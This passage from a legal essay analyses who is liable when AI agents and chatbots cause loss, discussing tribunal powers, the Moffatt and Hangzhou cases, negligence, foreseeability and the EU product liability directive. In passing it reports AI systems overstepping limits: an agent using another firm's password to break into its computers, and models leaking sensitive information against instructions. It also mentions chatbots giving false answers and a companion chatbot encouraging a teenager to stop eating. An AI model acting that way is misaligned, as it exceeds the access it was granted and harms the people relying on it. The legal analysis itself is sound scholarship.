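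Her main claim is for the $1,200. The tenancy statute makes a landlord pay for losses caused by a false reference from its "representative", and it is unclear whether that term covers an AI agent. The tribunal would probably begin with the plain cases, as Hart suggests. A caretaker who answers the landlord's mail is a representative. Sam did the same job from the same mailbox, and the purpose of the statute is to make landlords answer for references that go out in their name. On the other side, another section requires every representative to have a home or business address, which suggests that the legislature was thinking of people. The tribunal might write:

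"The company gave the program its mailbox and its rent records, and let it reply to outsiders on the company's behalf. In these circumstances the reference came from the company's representative. The company must pay Ms Reyes $1,200."

Another member could reasonably have reached the opposite result. The ruling also does not make AI agents representatives under every statute. Even under this one, it does not cover a program that the landlord never allowed to write to outsiders.

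Reyes also claims a double payment, which the statute allows if an employee of the landlord knew that the reference was false. No employee saw the reference before the agent sent it. The tribunal would write:

"The statute requires that an employee knew the reference was false. None did. The claim for a double payment fails."

Existing law gives a clear answer here. The statute may be open to criticism for allowing a company to avoid the double payment by leaving its mail to a program, but a member who stretched "knew" to include anything an employee could have discovered by checking would be rewriting it.

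Finally, Reyes wants $500 for the humiliation of confiding in a program for a year. Suppose that in her jurisdiction no statute, contract term or earlier decision requires a business to tell people that they are writing to an AI system. The tribunal would look for an analogy, and the closest might be the law on misrepresentation, which compensates people who lose money by relying on a false statement. Reyes lost no money by believing that Sam was human. The tribunal would write:

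"Ms Reyes was understandably upset, but she has not identified a legal right that the company infringed. This claim is dismissed."

The result might differ if the tribunal's statute let it order whatever payment was "fair" between landlord and tenant. The tribunal would then have a rule to apply, although a very open-ended one.

The tribunal dismissed two of the claims, and those dismissals were as much decisions as its ruling on the claim that succeeded. Each left Reyes without the money and would normally stop her from bringing the same claim again. Each also depended on a view of the law. One dismissal assumed that the statute required an employee's knowledge, and the other that Reyes had no legal right to be told about Sam.

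This makes premise (3) harder to defend. If there is no rule about Sam's identity, and deciding without a rule makes new law, then dismissing the claim makes new law just as allowing it would. A defender of the premise could reply that a dismissal applies a background rule, under which claimants lose unless some law entitles them to win. Raz's view of silence supports that reply. But then the tribunal has a rule to apply, so it can decide the case.

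The tribunal could also decline to decide. Unlike a dismissal, this would leave Reyes free to take her claim to a court. But the court would face the same gap in the statutes, and she would have paid for two sets of proceedings.

### How French and Swiss judges decide new cases

Civil-law countries provide a practical test of premise (3), since their judges decide new cases without formally binding precedent. Article 4 of the French Civil Code of 1804 allows a judge to be prosecuted for refusing to decide a case because the law is silent, obscure or insufficient. Article 5 forbids judges to decide cases by laying down general rules. If deciding a case on which the law is silent always meant laying down a general rule, article 4 would require what article 5 forbids. The drafters evidently thought that a judge could settle such a dispute without changing other people's rights.

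In *Some Observations on the Role of the Judge Under the Swiss Civil Code*, von Overbeck (1977) takes article 4 as evidence that the French drafters had already rejected the Revolution's idea of a complete code, though one could also read the article as asserting that the Code always contains an answer if the judge looks hard enough.

In practice, a French court that meets a new problem bases its judgment on an existing provision it can interpret to cover the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in some legal systems lawyers may cite earlier cases to a court, but the court may justify its decision only by other legal materials, such as legislation. French courts dealt with the motor vehicle in roughly this way. The 1804 Code made people responsible for damage caused by things in their keeping. In the *Jand'heur* case of 1930, in which a lorry had hit a girl, France's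 highest civil court relied on that provision, written long before lorries were in use, to hold that a vehicle's keeper could be liable without proof of fault.

Later French courts followed *Jand'heur*, and rulings like it have considerable informal authority. According to a 2013 lecture on the French legal site mafr.fr, case law is an accepted source of law in France, and judges now openly exercise a lawmaking power that they used to present as merely applying statutes. Ricou (2015), in *Le silence au service de la production juridictionnelle du droit*, likewise attributes substantial lawmaking power to the ordinary French courts. Ricou argues that every legal system has gaps and that judges must fill them to avoid denying justice, despite the ban on general rulings.

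Switzerland is more explicit. Article 1 of the *Swiss Civil Code* (1907) requires a court that finds no applicable provision to turn to customary law and, if there is none, to decide "in accordance with the rule that it would make as legislator". In doing so, the court must follow established doctrine and case law. Von Overbeck explains that the drafters left gaps on purpose, partly because twenty-five jurisdictions with very different legal ideas had to accept the Code, and general rules may have been easier to agree on than specific ones.

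Under article 1 of the Swiss Code, the judge looks for a rule that would also suit later cases, while under article 4 the judge looks for the fairest decision in a single case. Article 4 applies, for example, when someone cuts off a neighbour's water source without being at fault and the judge has to decide whether to award damages and how much. Von Overbeck finds that the difference between the two articles tends to disappear in practice, because a rule made under article 1 can be very specific, and judges using their discretion under article 4 still develop general criteria and look at earlier awards.

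The Swiss call the problem with Reyes's double payment an improper gap, meaning that a provision exists but gives an undesirable or unjust result. Correcting it is normally the legislature's job, although Swiss courts can set such a provision aside to some extent. Von Overbeck warns that no precise line separates filling a gap from interpreting an unclear term, so some AI cases may not fit clearly into either category.

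Swiss law supports premise (3) to the extent that it expects a judge who fills a gap to think in general terms. A member deciding whether Sam was a representative should ask whether the same reasoning would be acceptable for every landlord with a similar program. But a legislature's rule would bind all those landlords as soon as it came into force, while the member's reasoning binds only one of them. Swiss rulings do gain authority over time. Von Overbeck writes that nobody can apply the Code correctly without knowing the Federal Court's case law, and that the court developed most of the Swiss rules on which country's law governs a contract or an injury.

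### New law for two parties or for everyone

A critic could say that France and Switzerland prove the opposite, because judges in both countries plainly make law and only the label differs. When existing law permits either answer about Sam, the tribunal's choice imposes an obligation that the company did not clearly have before, even if the tribunal calls that choice "interpretation".

The critic is right that the ruling may create something new between Reyes and the company, but (1a) prohibits only general rules that bind people outside the case. The argument works only if "making new law" means the same thing in premises (1) and (3). If it means settling an open question between two parties, premise (3) is often true, but tribunals are allowed to do that. If it means making a rule that binds people outside the case, tribunals of this kind are not allowed to do that, but premise (3) is false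 because they can decide the case without making such a rule.

It is also often hard to say how much of a ruling is new. Endicott observes that judges who hold a defendant liable typically do not specify whether they are enforcing an existing liability or imposing a new one, and argues that they can do justice without deciding which. His test is whether the legislature, earlier courts or other legal institutions had already committed the court to act on each of its reasons. In Reyes's case, the statute had already committed the tribunal to holding landlords responsible for references sent on their behalf, so the $1,200 award relies mostly on old law. Nothing had committed it to compensating people for the humiliation of confiding in a program, so awarding $500 for that would have been almost entirely new law.

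This test also shows what a court can do that a tribunal usually can't. Endicott discusses Dworkin's imaginary claimant Mrs Sorenson, who was injured by a carelessly made drug. Eleven companies sold the drug, and she cannot prove that she took any particular company's pills, so she asks each company to pay in proportion to its market share. Endicott argues that even if no existing law gives her that right, the law may give a court the power to create it, and sometimes to overrule a precedent that stands in the way. A tribunal under (1a) would have to follow a binding precedent that required proof of which company caused the injury, so she would lose there but might win in a higher court. The original argument is therefore right that some claimants need a court, but this is because a tribunal would have to dismiss their claims, not because it lacks the power to decide them.

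The critic's better point is that rulings can influence people they don't bind. If twenty tribunal members in a row treated programs like Sam as representatives, landlords would sensibly start behaving as if a statute required it.

A careful tribunal's interpretation of a statute can have what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls theoretical authority, meaning it gives good reason to believe the law already was as the tribunal said. But a truly open question had no single correct answer before the first member ruled on it, so that ruling is poor evidence of what the law already was.

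If either answer was permissible, an earlier decision carries weight mainly because of equality: it seems unfair to make one landlord pay and excuse another in the same position. According to the encyclopedia, the equality argument is strongest in these cases and weak where the earlier decision was a mistake, because fairness does not require repeating mistakes. The first ruling about Sam could therefore influence later ones considerably, but a landlord in the next case could still argue that the first member got it wrong, and the next member could agree.

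### The losing party's lack of notice

The company might also object that it learned what "representative" meant only when it lost. The Supreme Court pointed out in *Chenery* that this objection applies to courts as well. In a 1910 dissent that *Prospective Revision of Precedent* (2016) quotes, Justice Holmes wrote that judicial decisions had operated retrospectively "for near a thousand years". That long history does not make the practice fair. *The right to protection from retroactive criminal law* recounts that English courts also created crimes retrospectively, including blasphemy in 1676.

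Dworkin's view gives an ordinary person no more practical warning than Hart's if that person cannot work out which principle will prevail. His view seems to avoid the problem, because if principles already settled the case, the law already existed. But a lecturer in Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Spring 2024* (2024) points out that Dworkin does not make it easy to tell how principles weigh against one another.

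Endicott has a better reply, which is that the rule of law opposes arbitrary power, and a retroactive decision need not be arbitrary. The drug companies already had a duty to take care, and the ruling would upset only their expectation of escaping the consequences of breaking it. Similarly, Reyes's landlord knew it had to pay for false references from its representatives. It had little reason to expect that giving the job to a program would free it from that duty.

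Endicott accepts that some retroactive rulings would be unfair. A new liability might conflict with an existing scheme of regulation and state compensation, or make careful manufacturers pay for careless ones. The landlord's case would also be stronger if the landlord had relied in good faith on official advice, a concern the Court raised in *Bell Aerospace*.

Negligence law has always involved some surprise of this kind. As Hart notes in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, people must take reasonable care before anyone has officially defined it, and may learn only afterwards from a court what they should have done. He thought this was unavoidable where situations vary too much for a detailed rule to be written in advance, as they do in the tasks people now give AI agents.

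A tribunal might try to spare the company by applying its interpretation only to future references. In US federal courts, this practice peaked under Chief Justice Earl Warren in the 1950s and 1960s. Beswick, in the *Yale Law Journal*, considers it defective and expects the present Supreme Court to abandon it. The practice would suit a tribunal under (1a) even less, because Reyes would get nothing and the ruling would affect only landlords who had taken no part in the case. The tribunal would be attempting to make a general rule, which it has no power to do.

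Lack of notice matters more when the remedy is a punishment. If the company pays Reyes $1,200, it bears a loss that would otherwise fall on someone who did nothing wrong. A double payment exceeds her loss and is meant to deter. Criminal courts often resolve doubts in the defendant's favour, and a tribunal would have good reason to do the same with any unclear words in the double-payment section.

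## Negligence when a chatbot or model causes the loss

Premise (2), that existing law has no rule for some harms caused by model behaviour, looks weakest in the law of negligence. A claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and so caused a reasonably foreseeable loss. The defendant is always a person or a company, and the tribunal can judge how carefully they acted without deciding what a model knew or wanted.

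### The Air Canada chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that someone who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page of the website that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price, applied for a partial refund within a week, and then exchanged emails with the airline for months. A representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

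Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal without a lawyer, and one of Air Canada's employees represented the airline. Moffatt never used the term "negligent misrepresentation". The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, recognised that this was the complaint and took the legal test from *Queen v. Cognos*, a 1993 decision of the Supreme Court of Canada about what an employer had told a job applicant. The test has five elements, and Rivers found all of them:

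1. The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care. Air Canada did, because it was a business providing a service to a consumer.
2. The defendant's statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading. The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's policy.
3. The defendant made the statement negligently. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate.
4. The claimant reasonably relied on the statement. Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.
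5. The reliance caused a loss. Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at the full fare.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was only part of the website, and it made no difference whether the wrong information came from a chatbot or a static page. Air Canada also relied on the terms of its tariff, but never gave the tribunal a copy.

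An airline employee had told Moffatt by telephone that the reduced fare was about $380 each way, and Air Canada offered no other figure. After adding taxes and charges, Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, which makes $812.02. (The prices listed in the decision actually give a difference of $670.88, so two slips in addition seem to have cost Moffatt $20.)

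### Reasonable care or automatic responsibility

The decision is weakest on the third element. Rivers observed that Air Canada had not explained why its bereavement page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should check one part of a website against another. These are good reasons to find that Moffatt's reliance was reasonable, but they do not identify anything Air Canada did wrong when it built, tested or maintained the chatbot. Air Canada had not told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was.

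Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, regrets this lack of information. The airline might have explained how it trained and tested the chatbot, and argued that the answer was wrong but not negligent. Sookman later added that, according to a Canadian Bar Association magazine, the chatbot did not use AI. If that is correct, *Moffatt* belongs with older cases on ordinary software, such as a 1972 American decision that bound an insurer to a policy renewal its computer had made. The judges reasoned that a computer does only what its programmers tell it. This is a poor description of a modern AI model, so the older cases may not extend to one without further argument.

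Rivers wrote that Air Canada was "responsible for all the information on its website" in answer to the airline's argument that the chatbot's statement was not its own. The sentence sounds like strict liability, but a company can be the author of whatever its chatbot tells customers and still escape liability because it took reasonable care over accuracy. *Cognos*, which binds the tribunal, requires negligence, so the decision would contain a plain legal error if Rivers had meant to make Air Canada liable however careful it had been.

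A more charitable reading is that Rivers inferred carelessness from the evidence. The wrong answer concerned Air Canada's own refund policy, which the airline could easily have checked, and Air Canada produced nothing to show that anyone had. Rivers explicitly drew a similar inference about the fare, assuming that Air Canada would have produced a different figure if it had one. But the decision does not apply this reasoning to the standard of care, so a later member would have to choose between the two readings. An airline with good test records might win under this one but would lose under the other.

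No later tribunal appears to have followed *Moffatt* or made that choice. Jasper Wong, writing in the English barristers' magazine *Counsel*, says it seems to be the only authority directly on point, and notes that Rivers found a duty of care without citing authority for it. Wong thinks leading UK Supreme Court cases on professional advice point to a duty in England too. One reason for the shortage of rulings is that few people who receive a wrong answer from ChatGPT would find it financially worthwhile to sue its developer, OpenAI.

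Wong considers the extent of the duty the hardest issue. A company that markets its chatbot as an "intelligent assistant" might owe its customers roughly the service of a human secretary. A general disclaimer probably should not eliminate the duty, because it would not do so for a person who gave detailed legal advice for a fee. But users can also manipulate a chatbot into producing surprising statements, and it would be odd if every such statement enlarged the company's duty.

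### The Hangzhou ruling

In China, the Hangzhou Internet Court reached the opposite result in a case that looks similar, dismissing the claim in December 2025. The Chinese press reported the decision widely in January 2026. The judgment was still unpublished in February, according to the law firm King & Wood Mallesons in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026). The firm's account relies on a notice the court issued on 29 December.

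The fullest press account is *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), in the Zhejiang legal newspaper 浙江法治报. In June 2025 a user surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot app about applying to a university. The app gave false information about a campus, and when Liang objected, it repeated that the campus existed and offered 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong. After Liang gave it the admissions information from the university's website, the app admitted the error and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

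The court first held that the offer did not bind the company. An AI system is not a person in Chinese civil law, so it cannot make a promise or act as the company's agent or messenger. The company had not used the model to express an intention to pay, and there was no evidence that the company had agreed to be bound by whatever the model generated. Users also could not yet reasonably rely on a randomly generated offer of this kind.

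On the false information, the court applied the ordinary fault rule in the Civil Code instead of the no-fault rules for defective products. It divided the provider's duty of care into three parts. A provider has a strict duty to review for content that the law prohibits. It must warn users conspicuously that answers may be wrong, and give a specific warning at the right moment when important interests are at stake. It must also use the technical measures common in the industry to make answers more accurate. The court found that this provider had taken reasonable care, because it had put warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the interface, and had used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up relevant documents before it answers.

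Liang would have lost even if the provider had been careless. He claimed to have missed a chance to apply to the university and to have spent money on checking facts and pursuing the claim, but he offered no evidence of a loss. The court also found that the false information had not materially affected his decision about whether to apply. The case is therefore a weaker test of reasonable care than it appears, because the court did not have to weigh its finding on care against a serious injury.

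The two decisions are mostly compatible. Air Canada's chatbot answered customers' questions about the airline on the airline's website, and Air Canada offered no evidence that it had taken care. The app in Liang's case answered questions about almost anything and carried warnings, and there was evidence of what its provider had done to improve it. Liang, unlike Moffatt, also failed to prove a loss.

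The difference between the two chatbots would probably matter in English law. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published the final version of the legal statement that Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the Taskforce expects courts to treat a chatbot's statement as the company's own if the company presents the chatbot as communicating with its authority. This is less likely if the provider clearly labels the output as AI-generated and states that nobody reviews it. A court taking this approach would be more likely to attribute a chatbot's statement to Air Canada than to Liang's provider.

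### How much care is enough

Neither case gives a complete standard of care for chatbots. The British Columbia Law Institute, a law reform body in the same province as Moffatt's tribunal, made the most detailed attempt in its *Report on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2024). Its committee of lawyers, engineers and doctors chose not to recommend a fixed standard, because international agreement on good practice was still at an early stage. Instead, it listed practices that recur in policy documents from many countries. Developers should check the quality of their data, have the system independently validated, build in logs, and keep monitoring and updating the system after release. Companies that use the system should follow the developer's recommendations, train their staff and monitor how it performs.

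Under Canadian law, such practices guide the judge but don't decide the case. A company that follows its industry's custom can still be negligent if the custom is careless, and one that breaches a regulation is not automatically liable. The Hangzhou court gave industry practice more weight. According to CTILS, the court generally expects a provider to reach the average level of reliability in the market. If every company tested its chatbots badly, that standard would excuse them all, but a Canadian tribunal could still find them careless.

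In a case like *Moffatt*, a tribunal could apply these ideas without much technical knowledge. Before releasing the chatbot, the airline could have asked it customers' fifty most common questions about refunds and compared the answers with the policy, then repeated the check whenever the policy changed. If the airline had done this and the chatbot still gave one strange answer in ten thousand, a finding of negligence would be hard to defend.

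More dangerous uses require more care. The Hangzhou court noted that providers of medical advice, psychological counselling or emotional companionship must meet higher technical requirements and take special steps to protect users. A welcome-page warning would therefore be much weaker evidence of reasonable care if the user were the lonely teenager whose companion chatbot encouraged them to stop eating. King & Wood Mallesons considers it an open question what further safeguards a provider would need in such a case.

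The standard also changes over time. A judge of the Hangzhou court, commenting in 浙江法治报, preferred fault to strict liability partly because courts can adjust what they expect as the technology improves. The Taskforce predicts that professionals could sometimes be negligent for not using AI, for example where a radiologist misses a cancer that an available system would have found.

### Behaviour that nobody foresaw

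Foreseeability is harder, because even a model's developer often cannot predict what it will do. Greg Blue (2024), in *Release of Report on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, writes that concepts such as fault and foreseeability come "somewhat unstuck" when a human did not make the decision.

The Law Commission gives the hypothetical example of a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning a home. The robot had never hurt anyone in an enormous number of rigorous tests by its makers. Nobody can discover whether it misclassified the child as rubbish or calculated that the home would stay cleaner if the child could not make a mess. The makers argue that they could not have foreseen the injury.

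The Commission sees a problem with that defence, because negligence law does not require anyone to foresee exactly how the harm came about, and even a very small risk can be foreseeable. It is enough to foresee that a machine moving around the same rooms as an infant might somehow hurt the infant. The parents could still lose if the makers took every reasonable precaution, but that would be because the makers had met the standard of care and so had not breached their duty, rather than because the law has no rule for robots.

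The Commission therefore worries that foreseeability could become too easy to prove. If "unexpected outcomes are expected" from AI, every harm an AI system causes might count as foreseeable. The British Columbia Law Institute worries that foreseeability could be too hard to prove. Canadian courts describe a foreseeable harm as a "real risk" or the "natural result" of an act, and these phrases draw on human experience of cause and effect. The Institute expects that courts applying such tests would seldom find an AI system's novel behaviour foreseeable, so its victims would have less protection than victims of human carelessness.

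Which worry is justified depends largely on how generally one describes the harm. Hardly anyone could have foreseen that the software agent described earlier would find another firm's password and use it to enter that firm's computers. But it is quite foreseeable that an agent with internet access and orders to finish a job might go where it has no permission to go. Experiments like the one in which models leaked sensitive information against express instructions make this even more foreseeable.

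The Institute recommends the more general description, with limits. It would have courts treat unpredictability itself as a known risk, then consider what people knew about the system at the time, what its makers intended it for, and what other uses or misuses they could predict. On this approach, a company that gives an agent access to its bank account should guard against unexpected payments, but need not guard against every conceivable loss from running a computer program.

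The Institute wrote its recommendations so that judges could adopt them without waiting for legislation. A tribunal limited by (1a) could adopt them too, unless binding precedent required a narrower description of the harm. A broad view of foreseeability would shift most of the argument to the precautions companies took, but it would not make them liable for every harm.

Existing negligence law may still handle some cases badly. The UK Taskforce is generally confident that English law can cope with AI, but A&O Shearman reports that the Taskforce sees a difficulty with highly autonomous agents, especially when several interact. Courts may find it hard to hold AI providers liable for such agents without developing the law. A claimant harmed by them, like Mrs Sorenson in the drug case, might need a higher court.

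### Developer or deployer

In *Moffatt* nobody asked who had built the chatbot, because the customer had dealt only with Air Canada. In other cases the company closest to the victim may have done nothing careless. The Law Commission imagines a healthcare provider that orders a diagnostic system from a contractor. The contractor takes another company's general-purpose model and trains it further on medical data prepared by a third company, while a fourth writes the surrounding software. The system then gives a wrong diagnosis, and a patient is harmed. The healthcare provider probably owes the patient a duty of care, but it may have used the system as its makers intended. The company that prepared the data may have had more influence over the diagnosis, but it is far removed from the patient, and it is unclear whether it owes them a duty.

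Negligence law already deals with long supply chains. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held that a manufacturer of ginger beer could owe a duty to a woman who had bought nothing from it and said she found a snail in her bottle. It is uncertain how far this principle reaches when the manufacturer supplies a general-purpose model that thousands of other companies adapt.

According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty of care for uses it could not foresee. A company that builds a specific tool, such as a program for reading medical scans, may owe one if it knew or should have known that errors were likely, harmful and hard for a radiologist to notice. The Taskforce also suggests that a company that issues updates to fix known risks may be more likely to have taken on a duty. This could discourage updates,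 although leaving a known fault unfixed would also be risky for the company.

The British Columbia Law Institute compares an AI system to a complex product and would make its developer owe a duty of care to anyone the system may affect. The developer of a component, including an AI module inside someone else's software, should owe a duty similar to a parts manufacturer's. Ordinary negligence principles would govern companies that deploy the system. If the courts accepted the Institute's advice, a foundation-model developer would find it harder to argue in British Columbia than in England that it owed the victim no duty.

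Pinsent Masons reports the Taskforce's view that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. As the user does less, the developer becomes the natural defendant, but with highly autonomous agents it may also be harder to identify what the developer should have done differently. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that in most real examples someone's decision to use AI, or not to use it, causes the harm. That is a fair answer to the idea that nobody is responsible, but it doesn't establish that the decision was careless.

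Some deployers can be liable without being careless. English law imposes "non-delegable" duties on hospitals towards their patients and on employers towards their staff, so they remain responsible if someone else does the work badly. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports the Taskforce's conclusion that a party with such a duty is likely to be liable for harm an AI system causes, even if it was not negligent in deciding to use the system. A hospital could then ask the developer to contribute to the damages. Because this strict responsibility is already part of the law, a tribunal with jurisdiction over the claim could apply it openly. A customer asking about an airline refund would not ordinarily be owed such a duty.

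*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of British MPs and peers, finds that powerful developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are worse placed to notice risks or prevent harm. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever can best prevent the harm. UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) adds that the laws that might apply to AI apply mainly when it is deployed. The committee proposes legal duties of due diligence at every stage of the supply chain, which would vary with a company's role and the gravity of the risk.

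This is evidence of a gap in the sense that the law's answer seems wrong. A small clinic might have to pay for a fault that only a large developer could have found, and its contract might prevent it from recovering the money. But the patient would still have a claim that a tribunal could decide. The tribunal could not impose the committee's proposed duties until Parliament enacted them, but it could consider a company's ability to prevent the harm when deciding what care was reasonable.

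### Agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin of Yale Law School propose a more general way to fit AI into existing law. They argue that present AI systems do not have intentions as people do, so legal rules that depend on intention may let the people behind those systems escape liability. They prefer objective standards, which depend on whether conduct was reasonable rather than on what anyone intended. They compare an AI program to an agent who acts for someone else, and hold the people and companies that design and use it responsible. In their view, replacing a human agent with a program should not lower a company's duty of care.

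Comparing the chatbot to a human clerk works well for *Moffatt*. If a clerk at Air Canada had carelessly misstated the refund policy, the airline would have had to pay. It seems unfair for customers to lose that protection because the airline replaced the clerk with a chatbot. A tribunal would also need no evidence about machine learning to ask how a reasonable clerk would have answered.

That simplicity is also open to objection. The British Columbia Law Institute rejected similar ideas because it concluded that non-human behaviour cannot be judged by human reasonableness, and that treating an AI system as a notional agent is too close to strict liability. A model may solve a problem that defeats experts and then fail at one that any clerk could answer, so the failure is weak evidence that its developers were careless. If the company must pay whenever the model gives an answer that no reasonable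 clerk would have given, it must pay even if it tested the model thoroughly.

The Institute opposes strict liability partly because defendants who must pay however careful they are have less incentive to improve. This argument is not very convincing, because a company that pays for every harm still saves money by preventing the harms that are cheap to prevent. The Institute's stronger argument is that strict liability is unfair to companies that have done everything one could reasonably ask of them.

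Ayres and Balkin could reply that employers already pay for careless employees, however well they trained them. But that rule depends on an employee who is legally at fault. According to Mishcon de Reya, the Taskforce concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because the system is not a legal person. An English tribunal could not simply extend the rule to chatbots while higher authority required a human wrongdoer. It could, however, judge the company's own design, testing and supervision by an objective standard, because negligence law already does so. A customer who got a wrong answer would then win only if the company had skipped a sensible check.

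## Defective products and proof of what a model did

Negligence law leaves some injured people without compensation because the makers of the system that hurt them took every reasonable precaution. The law of defective products can help some of them, because liability depends mainly on whether the product was unsafe and much less on the company's conduct.

### Strict liability and software

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer must pay for injuries caused by a defect in its product, even if it was careful and did not know of the defect. California's Supreme Court adopted the rule in 1963, in a case about a man injured by a home power tool. Most other American states followed, and in 1985 the European Community required its members to adopt a similar rule. In Canada's common-law provinces, an injured person still normally has to prove negligence, so British Columbia's Civil Resolution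 Tribunal could not apply strict liability to a chatbot.

George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) lists the usual kinds of product defect in American law as manufacturing defects, design defects and missing or ineffective warnings. A car with one badly welded brake pedal has a manufacturing defect. If every car of that model has its pedals too close together, the design is defective. A chatbot that gives a dangerous reply once in ten thousand conversations doesn't fit either category well. The reply is a rare departure from what the developer wanted, like the bad weld, but it came from the same model as the 9,999 harmless ones. The choice of category could decide the case, because a carmaker is liable for the bad weld however good its quality control was, whereas many states require a plaintiff alleging a design defect to show that a reasonable, safer design was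 available, which brings back much of the negligence inquiry.

All this depends on whether a chatbot is a product. Courts developed strict liability for physical goods and have often refused to extend it to information. In 1991 a federal appeal court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, and rejected a product claim by two people who became critically ill after relying on a mushroom guide. A developer can argue that its chatbot's answers are information, like the contents of that guide, while an injured user will argue that the chatbot is a defective product, like a power tool without a guard.

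### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles the question for Europe by defining software as a product. Pliauskaite's *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (2024) lists AI systems and software used over the internet among the products covered. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially. The directive sets out what member states' own laws must achieve by 9 December 2026. The new rules cover products that first reach the market or enter service on or after that date, and the 1985 rules still govern older ones. It is not obvious which rules govern a chatbot that went on sale in 2025 and has changed every month since.

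A product is defective under the Directive if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how the company presented the product, how people would foreseeably use it, whether it keeps learning after release, and the needs of its intended users. The teenager whose companion chatbot encouraged them to stop eating was entitled to expect more protection than an adult who uses a general-purpose assistant to draft letters, if the company designed the app for lonely young people. A warning would count as part of the product's presentation, but a liability exclusion in the terms of service would not bind the teenager.

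Product liability can give a different result from negligence. In the Law Commission's example, a thoroughly tested household robot injures an infant. Under the Directive, the parents could argue that an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the injury. If the court accepted this, it would have to presume that the robot was defective. The makers could try to rebut that presumption. They would also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, including any period when they still controlled the robot.

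How that defence would apply to AI is uncertain because, as with foreseeability, much depends on how generally one describes the defect. If the defect is described as a tendency to behave strangely occasionally, the makers could have discovered it before they sold any robots. Member states may also keep existing laws that deny manufacturers this defence, so the parents' chances could depend on where they live.

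The Directive also helps claimants when a product has a long supply chain. The manufacturer of a finished product is liable for defective components it agreed to include, and so is the component's manufacturer. A company that built a defective model could therefore be liable alongside the company that put it in an app. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then markets it counts as its manufacturer. That rule might cover a clinic's supplier that retrained a general-purpose model to read scans.

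### Disclosure and presumptions

The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. That would often be impossible without the company's records, so once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the Directive requires the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it has. If the teenager suffers a medically recognised eating disorder and brings a claim, the chat history and a doctor's report would probably make it plausible. The company might then have to disclose safety tests and reports of similar conversations, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can also protect trade secrets and require the company to present technical material in an understandable form.

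If the company does not disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the chatbot was defective. If the company discloses it but technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided the claimant shows they are likely. Once a defect is established, the court must also presume that it caused the damage if that kind of damage is typical of the defect. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with evidence that the eating disorder began before the teenager installed the app.

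The presumption for difficult cases may matter less in Ireland than in much of the EU. Irish civil courts decide most facts on the balance of probabilities, so a claimant who has shown that a defect is likely may have proved it without the presumption. In countries where judges expect something closer to certainty, the presumption could determine the outcome.

The Directive gives all these powers to "a national court", a term it does not define. A member state that sent product claims to a tribunal would be wise to give it the same powers expressly. Otherwise the company could object that the tribunal had no right to order disclosure, and a claimant with the law on their side might be left without evidence.

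### Losses outside the directive

Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, personal injury, damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data. Property used exclusively for work is excluded, as is data used for professional purposes. Jake Moffatt would have no claim, since Air Canada's chatbot cost him only money. Dana Reyes would have no claim for the flat she lost. The firm whose computers an AI agent entered with a borrowed password would have no claim either, both because it is a company and because its computers were for business. National rules on contract and negligence still apply to all three.

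The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have helped with some of these cases, but withdrew it in 2025. It would have covered fault-based claims by companies as well as individuals. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presumed a breach of duty if the defendant refused. If a claimant had proved fault, a court could in some circumstances have presumed that the fault caused what the AI system did. The directive would have made claims easier to prove without creating a new ground of liability, so claimants would still have had to show that the defendant had broken an existing rule.

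Incidents involving AI agents have since revived the debate. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, names Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss among the members of the European Parliament who see gaps in the legislation. They worry that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when AI companies' experiments cause harm. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, has maintained that the EU's AI Act adequately addresses the risks of autonomous agents. The Act lets regulators question and fine AI companies, but a fine does not compensate a firm whose systems an agent broke into.

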